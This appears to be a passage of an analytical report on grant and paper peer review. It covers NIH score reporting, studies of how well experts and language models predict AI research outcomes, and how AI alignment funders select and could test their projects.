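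Scientific societies mostly object that NIH would be hiding useful information from the people who need it. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) accepts that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but says they can still show an important difference between the top and bottom of a group. It also criticizes NIH for not naming the working group's members or publishing its analysis. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) argues that imperfect information is more useful than none, and that the final score is the only record of how the whole panel voted after discussion. The second point is true but matters less than it seems to, because most panel members rely heavily on the three assigned reviewers.

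Several groups suggested compromises. If NIH goes ahead, AIBS wants it to run a pilot first and keep showing scores to staff and councils. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, would report the categories alongside the scores and keep a record auditors could check. The Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* also raised concerns and offered alternatives.

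Some critics suspect a political motive. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule under which senior appointees would use their own judgement on grants and treat peer review as advisory. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a commentator's blog, notes that NIH's document doesn't mention appointees overruling scientists, but argues that the changes together shift power from a ranking that outsiders can audit to officials whose reasons are harder to check. That concern applies whatever the motive. If NIH destroyed or permanently withheld the scores, researchers could no longer test whether staff choices improve on them.

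The blogger DrugMonkey thinks NIH may already be working in roughly the proposed way. NIH funded nearly every application up to only the 4th percentile in the 2025 budget year, down from about the 9th. DrugMonkey also recognised funded grants that a panel they served on had seemingly given unremarkable scores, though this is one reviewer's recollection, without access to the final scores. If staff choices matter more, reviewers may start writing for the staff, and DrugMonkey wonders whether to praise "gold standard science" or an applicant's location.

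NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since comments closed on October 13, 2026. In its August notice, NIH promised to publish an analysis of the responses, but said only that it might use them to develop future policy. On November 2, DrugMonkey still described the plan as a proposal.

Under rules that NIH issued in September, applications that panels discuss will keep their overall scores at least through the January 2027 council round. The rules also replace the written account of each panel's discussion with a sentence on how far members agreed and a list of the main points behind the score. NIH shortened these accounts to cope with more than 35,000 applications, but the change leaves staff with less of the commentary that they would use instead of scores under the August proposal.

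## How well can experts predict results in AI research?

AI research is convenient for checking forecasts because an experiment can take days instead of years and researchers report results on shared tests. In the few studies that asked experts to judge AI research plans, the accuracy of their forecasts was close to chance, but the studies were too small to rule out moderate skill. Scores for finished papers, whose results reviewers can see, are somewhat related to later citations.

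### Rating ideas, then carrying them out

Lindner and Nakamura argued that a proper test of grant review would fund projects at random and stop anyone from improving them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did something close to this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They started with ideas for new ways to prompt language models, on topics such as reducing bias and improving factual accuracy. Experts had written some of the ideas and an AI system had generated the rest, and reviewers had scored them all in an earlier study.

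Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea on a topic the researcher had chosen as familiar, without revealing who or what had produced it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the core method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers. The table shows the average scores, from 1 to 10 (best), and how well the scores before and after the ideas were carried out correlated within each group.

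| | Human ideas: before | After | Correlation | AI ideas: before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The reviewers clearly overrated the AI system's ideas. A funder that relied on the first scores would have preferred those ideas, and it would have gained nothing, since they scored slightly worse than the human ideas once somebody had tried them. (The final difference could be due to chance.)

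For the 19 human ideas, the average predicted effectiveness was almost exactly right, but the correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.02. The reviewers knew roughly how well such ideas work in general but could not tell which ones would work.

With so few projects, these correlations are very imprecise. The combined correlation for the overall score across the two groups is about 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.30 to 0.33, so the true figure could be well above the correlation of roughly 0.09 between scores and citations among NIH's funded grants. Both sets of scores also contain random disagreement between reviewers, which would make any real skill look weaker than it is. Each score in the second set is also an opinion about a four-page paper, so the study can't show which projects turned out to matter.

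Changes that researchers made during the projects explain little of the drop. They made about three per project, mostly to datasets, models and prompts. The most serious type affected six AI ideas, where researchers replaced the planned human testers with automatic scoring because the testers were too expensive. Excluding those six ideas did not alter the main result.

A better explanation is that many of the first reviewers assumed the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that a paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. To keep grant reviewers from confusing a project's value with its chance of success, Stephan and Franzoni want to ask for the two separately. Once results existed, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which they had rarely mentioned before.

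Some features of a written plan impress readers whether or not the plan will work. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared proposals written by language models, and their ratings of overall quality closely followed how specific the proposals were. When two systems were about equally good, experts preferred the longer proposal in 53 to 59% of comparisons. Detail can be a sign of careful thought, but a language model can easily produce any amount of it, which may be partly why the AI ideas were rated so highly before anyone tried them.

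Similar features may mislead language models. *HindSight* (2026) checked whether AI-generated ideas resembled research published later. Ideas that a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to resemble it (a correlation of −0.29). This is weak evidence against the model's judgement, because an idea that nobody else has had would also fail to match.

### Which of two ideas will work better?

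In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of whether a forecaster could tell which of two competing methods had won on most of the tests in a paper. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions.

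Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in language technology, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each answer. The majority answer of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), where guessing would get half. The most accurate experts on each topic were together right 60% of the time.

The 60% is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best experts using the same 45 pairs. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average. Each expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, but this overstates how much the experts agreed, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people flipping coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

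Even so, 45 pairs are too few to show that the experts had no skill. The majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs may also have been unusually hard, since Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset. Their forecasting system got 64.4% of them right, compared with 77% of the full set of 1,585. And nine minutes is much less than a careful reviewer would spend on a grant proposal.

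That system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search engine for papers. Every test pair included at least one method published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answer. But it might have learned to recognise the paper's own method and choose it, since authors seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not lead it to choose that idea. Experts, by contrast, often chose mathematically complex methods that did not work.

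One test used unpublished work, which avoids the problem of publication. The system forecast whether the ideas in the study by Si and colleagues would beat an existing method, and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also report that language models without special training did no better than random guessing. This may understate the models' ability, because the researchers asked about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Under that rule, guessing at random each time would be right on only a quarter of pairs, while GPT-4.1 without special training was right on about half.

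### Newer forecasts by language models

Several groups have repeated this kind of test with more data and newer models. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of methods on standard tests. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) compared complete solutions to machine-learning problems. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict whether a single change to a working program would improve its score. Random guessing would be right about half the time in each case.

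| Study | Forecaster | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mule and colleagues | Small model trained on past pairs | 77.1% |
| Mule and colleagues | GPT-5, no special training | 61.1% |
| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 61.5% |
| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* | GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% |

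Bansal and colleagues come closest to testing a forecast made from a plan. They had three language models propose and then make 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or recognising dog breeds. Five models forecast the program's score after each change. Claude Opus 5.5 made the best forecasts, which explained 49% of the variance in outcomes (a correlation of 0.70).

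This is far higher than any correlation for single grants in the NIH studies, but the test was much easier. The forecaster saw the current program, its score and the exact lines of code that would change, and had to predict one number that the same program would soon produce. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so that outcomes would spread evenly in both directions, which is the reverse of range restriction. A funder chooses among proposals that are all meant to succeed, and separating those is harder than separating improvements from likely mistakes. Accuracy still varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 94% of the variance on spotting abusive comments and 39% on recognising dog breeds.

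Figures from Bansal and colleagues imply that the score changed by about 0.8 units for every unit of change Claude Opus 5.5 predicted, so the model's predictions were slightly too large. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects, because when a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model had typically predicted 1.2. But some of the largest effects come from luck, so any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict smaller ones. Comparing each forecast with what followed, as the 0.8 figure does, is therefore a fairer test.

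Knowledge of related experiments seems to improve predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving a model more research knowledge could improve its ranking of proposed changes more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer. Similarly, Novo Nordisk Foundation reviewers close to the topic made much better forecasts than those further from it.

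None of these newer studies had human experts make the same forecasts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people on a different skill, deciding which experiments to run. The 24 experts and 20 models were each given a research problem and a fixed amount of computing time, and a separate AI system wrote the code and reported the results. On a typical task, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time (the expert used 2.3 times as much, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37).

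A researcher in that study could try an idea, see it fail and move on within hours. Doing this well takes some foresight, but much less than committing several years of funding to a written plan. The experts also had strengths that the final scores don't show. The best of them measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement. The model whose transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn examined seldom did this.

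Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models, but not the experts, to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the smallest error that random variation allows. However, every task had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though this could be chance because there were only four tasks.

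### Do review scores identify the best finished papers?

AI researchers publish mainly at large conferences, where reviewers score complete papers. The best-known test of these reviews measured their reliability. In 2014, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same 166 submissions, and they reached different decisions on 25.9% of them, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*. The disagreement looks larger among accepted papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the submissions, each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with three quarters if they had decided at random.

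NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, and again about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*). Funding decisions show similar turnover, even though conference reviewers, unlike grant reviewers, can see the results.

Scores that unreliable can still predict something, as Wang's study of rejected papers showed. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation between scores and citations of 0.18 among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers in its data, and 0.49 among the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another outlet later published. The second figure is hard to believe. The most-cited tenth of these rejected papers averaged 214 citations and a review score of 5.32, while the least-cited tenth averaged 6 citations and a score of 5.06. With average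 scores this close, the correlation could be 0.49 only if scores hardly varied.

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Fan Huang looked for a link between review scores and disruption instead, using 36,113 submissions to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. Among the 8,586 accepted papers with enough data, the correlation between average review score and later disruption was −0.003. Because this sample excludes rejected papers, range restriction could hide a modest link. But accepted and rejected papers also had almost the same average disruption (0.760 and 0.762), which range restriction doesn't explain. Missing papers might explain it, because Huang couldn't find later versions of about 71% of rejected submissions, and the ones that did reappear were probably better than those that didn't.

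The null result may also be due to the disruption measure. It identified the most-cited 2% of papers with an AUC of 0.83, so it isn't pure noise. But it put one prize-winning paper at the 26th percentile and another at the 8th, apparently because later work stayed close to the papers those two had built on. It also counts only citations between ICLR submissions. In the same data, narrowly rejected papers had a median of about nine citations and clearly rejected ones about five, so reviewers seem to have recognised something other researchers would value, even if it wasn't disruption. Huang suggests that reviewers select for rigour and immediate contribution.

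### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their own papers best, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Su and colleagues reduced this problem at ICML, another leading AI conference, by asking authors with several submissions in 2023 to rank them against each other, so that no author could call every paper the best. They sent the survey just after the submission deadline, before any reviews, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. Su and colleagues could match 1,527 of these papers with citation records and counted their citations over 16 months.

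Papers that authors ranked first among their own received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. Su and colleagues compared authors with reviewers by selecting each author's best and worst papers, once by the author's ranking and once by the final review scores. They did this separately for accepted and rejected papers.

| Average citations | Best paper | Worst paper |
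|---|---|---|
| Accepted, by author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted, by review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected, by author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected, by review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. Among accepted papers, the difference comes from a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Because the comparison covers 280 authors, this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it is in. Without it, the top-ranked papers would average about 10 more citations than the bottom-ranked ones by the authors' rankings, and about 11 more by the review scores. Excluding the most important paper is a poor way to judge a method for finding important papers, but one success is weak evidence that authors can find others.

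For rejected papers, the authors' advantage is large and doesn't depend on any single paper. Part of it may still come from range restriction, because rejected papers all have fairly low review scores, while an author can rank them as clearly as any other papers.

Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, and 14 had the best review score among an author's submissions. That difference is too small to mean much. Many authors had only two or three papers in the comparison, so many of the 22 would have come first by chance.

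Authors can also make their own forecasts come true by promoting the paper they like best. Su and colleagues found that the results held up after they adjusted for self-citations and for how early authors posted a paper online. Talks, social media posts and follow-up work would be harder to adjust for.

The authors ranked finished work, and their rankings did not determine which papers ICML accepted. A funder could also ask applicants with several proposals to rank them, but the applicants would know less about how each project would turn out and would have more reason to rank strategically.

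### How much of a judgement can people put into words?

If experts judge partly by criteria they can't state, a scoring form might miss some of what they know. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of human preference can be captured by stated criteria in seven fields, from mathematics to comedy. For research papers, they tried to predict which ones would be accepted, win prizes or be highly cited.

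They compared two kinds of model. For the first, language models looked for criteria that separated successful papers from the others, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and then scored every paper on them. The second was trained directly on the papers' text and what had happened to them, as well as on the criteria scores. They measured both models' accuracy by AUC:

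share captured by stated criteria = (AUC with criteria only − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For example, if the criteria gave an AUC of 0.68 and the full model gave 0.80, the share would be (0.68 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50), or 60%. The actual shares for research papers were 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, stated criteria generally captured at least 85%. Peer review and creative writing had the largest shortfalls.

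Spangher and colleagues could not close the gap by searching for more criteria, improving their wording or using stronger models to apply them. They also removed misleading clues, such as a paper's topic and year. Two people read texts from several fields that scored much higher with the full model than with the criteria, and often described them as clear, surprising or novel. A scoring form can list these qualities, but a language model may not be able to identify them from a description.

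Acceptances and prizes are judges' verdicts, so a model that predicts them better may have learned the judges' prejudices along with their insight, and both would improve its accuracy. The study therefore doesn't show that funders should trust experts' intuition over stated criteria, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap consists of unspoken knowledge.

Citations reflect readers' reactions, which are closer to an outcome. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based model. But the full model was trained on thousands of finished papers whose citations were already known, and the comparison didn't include any reviewer's unstated judgement. To test whether such judgement improves forecasts, researchers would have to collect reviewers' overall scores and their ratings on each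 stated criterion for a set of plans, then see which better predicted the results.

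## Can alignment projects be judged from their written justifications?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A project might look for ways to catch a model deceiving its testers, or study why training gives models some goals and not others. Funders usually ask applicants for a research plan and an explanation, often called a theory of change or theory of impact, of how the work would make advanced AI less dangerous. Studies of grant review in other fields give some reason to distrust rankings based on such written justifications, but no published study seems to have compared alignment funders' scores with what the projects achieved.

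### What funders ask for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened a competition called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In the first stage, applicants had 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. The written justification falls mostly under actionability, which required applicants to "outline pathways for impact", such as how their findings would reach the people who could apply them.

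An application had to pass all five criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute's experts reviewed the first-stage applications, then spent about three weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the improved versions, and a selection board made the decisions. About one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, but three in five shortlisted projects won funding, so most of the selection happened at the first stage, which used a short form.

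Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview, puts its grants in this area at $400 million in 2025, roughly 70% of the total for all the funders listed. It usually finds projects through its own research, but it also holds open calls. Applicants to its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research began with a 300-word summary. The funder warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own motivations, which were to keep near-human-level AI systems under control and to find safety methods that would still work on far more capable ones. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists theory of change, track record and strategic judgement as the main first-stage criteria.

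Smaller funders are more flexible about written justifications. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund puts a clear theory of change first among its criteria but will also fund projects with a vaguer one, according to its *Our grantmaking process*. One manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers add their own scores, and the average has to pass a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026, asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some practical details, but doesn't require them to explain how the project would reduce risk. Evaluators rank the applications, and donors choose which evaluators to follow.

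Some funders also expect the person who chooses projects to give reasons. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports alignment work such as Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda, which appears in its *Mathematics for Safe AI*. According to ARIA's *Project review and selection process* (2024), programme directors recommend which projects to fund and must justify those recommendations internally.

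### How past grants turned out

The most systematic public review covers the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 grants from two rounds at least two years after the fund had made them, leaving out five others because of conflicts of interest. Some of the 23 were not for alignment research, such as those for educational videos and a community centre in Moscow.

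| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. If the six with little information all did so too, the total would be 17. Those six were also larger on average, at about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere at first took a lack of visible results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A study that relied on publications would have missed that work.

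Sempere found that grantees who already had experience with the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This is some evidence for relying on track records, though he rated the outcomes himself and could see who the grantees were. He didn't compare the outcomes with the fund managers' scores, so we can't tell from his review whether the managers ranked the projects well.

A later post, *Review of past grants*, criticizes EA Funds for publishing reports on its payments but few on outcomes. Its main example is a $100,000 grant in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer found no mention of the game online.

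Manifund, which gives individual grantmakers budgets to spend as they see fit, judges its own grants much more favourably. The best example in its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is the $143,000 that four of these grantmakers gave to the research organisation Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its grant like an early investment in a company and estimates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on the whole programme.

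One such success could justify the programme, as Manifund argues. But it can't show that the grantmakers chose better than a lottery would have, because that depends on how the projects they turned down would have done. Later funding is also a doubtful measure of success, because it records another funder's opinion and two funders can make the same mistake.

### The argument from grant studies

The case against ranking alignment projects by their written justifications goes roughly as follows:

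1. Among proposals good enough to fund, reviewers' scores only weakly predict which projects will have the most impact.
2. Reviewers may also mark down risky projects, including some that could matter most.
3. Alignment funders choose projects from similar documents.
4. Written justifications are therefore a poor basis for ranking alignment projects.

The first premise is well supported for NIH, where the correlation between scores and citations is only about 0.09 among funded grants. But an NIH score covers the whole application, including the methods and, in the years studied, the applicant's standing. Reviewers might judge a project's route to impact quite well but still give a score that mostly reflects their worries about its methods.

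In the Dutch experiment that withheld proposals from some panellists, the panels scored each project's use to society separately. Even panellists who had read the full proposals agreed on this score only slightly more often than chance. If scores follow a bell curve, two such panellists' scores had a correlation of about 0.08, so one panellist's score could correlate with actual usefulness at no more than √0.08, or about 0.29. The experiment was small and the true agreement may be higher, but it gives no reason to think people judge impact more reliably than they judge the research itself.

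The evidence for the second premise is that NIH was less likely to renew riskier grants, though it is hard to tell how much of this reflected a fair judgement that they were more likely to fail. Alignment funders often say they want risky projects. The ARM Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that expects a few successes to make up for its other investments. But the European Research Council also asked for high-risk proposals, and its panels still favoured applicants with conventional records. Selection rules also matter, because when an application must pass every criterion, as at the AI Security Institute, an exceptional idea cannot make up for doubtful feasibility.

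The third premise is the weakest. Alignment funders often rely on much more than a document. Coefficient Giving's staff look for projects themselves and hold calls with applicants, and the AI Security Institute's experts work with applicants for weeks. The written arguments also differ. A medical grant applicant can usually point to a disease and a gap in what is known about it, whereas an alignment researcher may have to argue that future AI systems will have a certain flaw, that the project can find a remedy, that the remedy will still work on more capable systems, and that developers will adopt it.

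Small disagreements about each step of such an argument compound quickly. Suppose one reader gives each of the four steps a 60% chance of being right, given the ones before, and another gives each an 80% chance. The first should give the whole chain a 13% chance (0.6⁴) and the second 41% (0.8⁴), a threefold difference. Written justifications in alignment could therefore be even harder to rank than ordinary grant proposals, which may strengthen the argument from grant peer review.

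Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that funders should stop asking for written justifications. Reviewers who can't rank good projects may still be able to reject those with no plausible route to a useful result. The ARM Fund also tries to screen out projects that could do harm, for example by speeding up AI development, and a written plan helps with that. Writing the justification may also improve the project, as the AI Security Institute evidently hopes when it helps applicants sharpen theirs. This benefit wouldn't show up in a correlation between scores and outcomes, because it would raise the quality of all the projects together.

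A funder that stops relying on written justifications also needs a better way to choose projects. No grant study shows that the usual suggestion, trusting the taste of experienced people without asking them to explain it, produces better forecasts. In Wang's test on AI papers, selecting by one reviewer's unusual enthusiasm worked no better than a lottery. At ARPA-E, directors who departed from reviewers' rankings did no obvious harm, but this does not show that they had better judgement.

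### Where alignment differs

Scores should be more useful when proposals vary more in quality, as they may when funders encourage a wide range of applicants. The AI Security Institute invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" the field, and Coefficient Giving encouraged researchers to submit a summary even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Finalists differ less in quality, which is another reason to trust written justifications more for screening than for choosing among the best.

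The small number of reviewers probably reduces accuracy. Twelve people evaluated applications in the 2025 round for the donor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Two of them, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn is again a major donor. Caleb Parikh, another Lightcone Commons evaluator, headed the Long-Term Future Fund and now advises its successor and manages the ARM Fund.

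Reviewers who share assumptions tend to make the same errors, and averaging their scores doesn't remove those errors. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is c, their average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

equivalent number of independent reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

With a correlation of 0.3, 12 reviewers are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones (12 ÷ 4.3), and even a thousand are equivalent to only 3.3. A funder that checked only whether its reviewers agreed would mistake their agreement for reliability.

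But a small field makes it easier to find reviewers who work on a proposal's topic. Such reviewers made better forecasts at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, though they also overrated many projects. Coefficient Giving said in its 2025 call that its 21 research areas were biased toward those its evaluators knew. This probably improves its judgement of the proposals it receives, but proposals on other topics are less likely to arrive or to get a sympathetic reading. Because so much of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving, its blind spots are harder to correct than those of one funder among many.

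Alignment also has no agreed measure of success. The Long-Term Future Fund says, in a description reproduced by the funding directory Granted AI, that there is "no robust way of knowing" whether success on proxy measures improves the long-term future. Citations are an especially poor measure of reduced risk. Other researchers might cite an alignment paper because it helps them build more capable models, which is one of the harms the ARM Fund tries to avoid. A developer might also change its training methods because of a confidential finding that is never cited.

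It is therefore hard to carry the NIH result over to alignment, even as a rough guide. Suppose reviewers' scores correlate with citations at 0.1, and citations correlate with reduced risk at 0.3. The correlation between scores and reduced risk could then be anywhere in this range:

0.1 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.1²) × (1 − 0.3²))

That runs from −0.92 to 0.98. The extremes are implausible, but a weak link with citations is mathematically compatible with either excellent or terrible judgement about risk. Still, if reviewers in other fields can barely predict citations, it would be surprising if alignment reviewers were very good at predicting something more remote. This is a plausibility argument, and no grant study has measured it.

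The field can also change during a project. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving said that AI agents still failed at many tasks a human expert could finish in a day, but that they could do more tasks every few months. A safety method designed for those agents might be obsolete by the end of a two-year grant, for reasons neither the applicant nor the reviewers could have foreseen.

But shorter projects also give funders faster feedback. The AI Security Institute recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months, whereas researchers testing NIH scores had to wait many years for citations. For governance projects, Coefficient Giving typically starts with one or two years of funding and considers renewal after seeing results. With this approach, the first written case doesn't need to be an accurate forecast, as long as the funder renews the right projects.

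### What people in the field say

Most of the published arguments come from people who run alignment funds, some of whom also do other work in AI safety. They disagree more about how much weight to give written justifications than about whether applicants should have reasons for their projects.

Tom Barnes lists an unclear theory of change as a common mistake in applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund. He thinks good applicants often know what they want to achieve and how they plan to do it. That fund supports a community rather than alignment research, and its managers can often see fairly quickly whether an event or a course has attracted people. His advice may suit such projects better than basic research, where even a good scientist can't always say how a result will be used.

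Oliver Habryka, who founded Lightcone Commons, is more concerned about how applying for funding affects applicants' honesty. He argues that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which makes evaluation adversarial. A theory of impact seems especially vulnerable to aggressive pitching because nobody can check it when the applicant writes it. Language models worsen the problem because they make it easy to produce a detailed and confident case, and reviewers have already overrated AI-generated research ideas that they judged on paper. Lightcone Commons shows its evaluators a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, next to each application.

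EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains why the Long-Term Future Fund was closing. In it, Parikh argues for relying on practitioners to choose grants. He thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time in contact with technical work to form deep views of their own, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that are overlooked or have low status. The fund therefore relied mostly on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to support. These people could still ask applicants for written justifications, since his argument is about who should read them. It also fits the finding that reviewers far from a topic predict poorly, although familiarity can bring favouritism. One reader responded that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

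Another objection to requiring explicit theories is that a funder will mostly get projects that match its own theory. Lowe Lundin, who runs the successor fund, argues that much early-stage funding begins with the funder's view of what should exist, and he expects many of his best grants to go to projects he wouldn't have known to ask for. This is a good reason to accept applications on any topic, but a weaker reason to let applicants leave out the explanation, since reviewers most need explanations of unfamiliar projects.

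Neuronpedia, another of Manifund's favourite grants, shows how little a project's original plan can matter. It received $2,500 in 2023, when it was an idea for a game. It later became a set of tools for examining the inside of AI models, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used. Even the most careful reader of the original case could not have predicted this. A funder that pays only for agreed milestones, as the AI Security Institute normally does, might have made the change harder. But Manifund picked this example because it went well, and many projects that abandon their plans presumably end as the video game about the off switch did.

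### A test a funder could run

A funder could test whether written justifications predict how projects turn out by recording reviewers' scores, funding some lower-ranked projects at random, and having people who don't know the scores judge the results. Lindner and Nakamura proposed a similar test for NIH. It would cost less for alignment grants, which are often smaller and shorter.

Reviewers would give each application several scores: one for the written case alone, one for the applicant's record, and one for their overall hunch before any discussion. If the funder helps applicants improve their proposals, as the AI Security Institute does, reviewers would score the proposals again afterwards. The funder would then remove applications that seem harmful or clearly incompetent and draw some or all of its grants at random from the rest. Nobody outside the funder should know which projects won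 by lottery, because other funders might treat a grant awarded without the lottery as a recommendation.

Two or three years later, a different group of experts would judge what each project had achieved, using reports with the names removed. They would also need to judge projects that published nothing. They shouldn't come from the same circle as the original reviewers, because a mistake shared by both groups would count as a correct forecast. In such a small field some judges would recognise projects anyway, so the funder should ask them to say when they do and check whether it changes the result.

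The number of projects needed depends on how strong the correlation is. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

projects needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The funder needs about 780 projects to detect an r of 0.1 (z = 0.1003) and about 85 to detect an r of 0.3 (z = 0.3095). The table uses the formula to give the weakest correlation that funders would have the same 80% chance of detecting in existing sets of grants, if they had recorded scores and judged every outcome.

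| Set of grants | Number | Weakest correlation it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | 0.35 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | 226 | 0.19 |
| Long-Term Future Fund since 2017 | 820 | 0.10 |

With 60 projects, a funder would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. It would need 13 rounds of that size to reach the 780 projects required, and the AI Security Institute writes in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Two rounds would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. One funder could therefore learn fairly soon whether its scores are good, but several would have to pool their data to distinguish slightly useful scores from useless ones.

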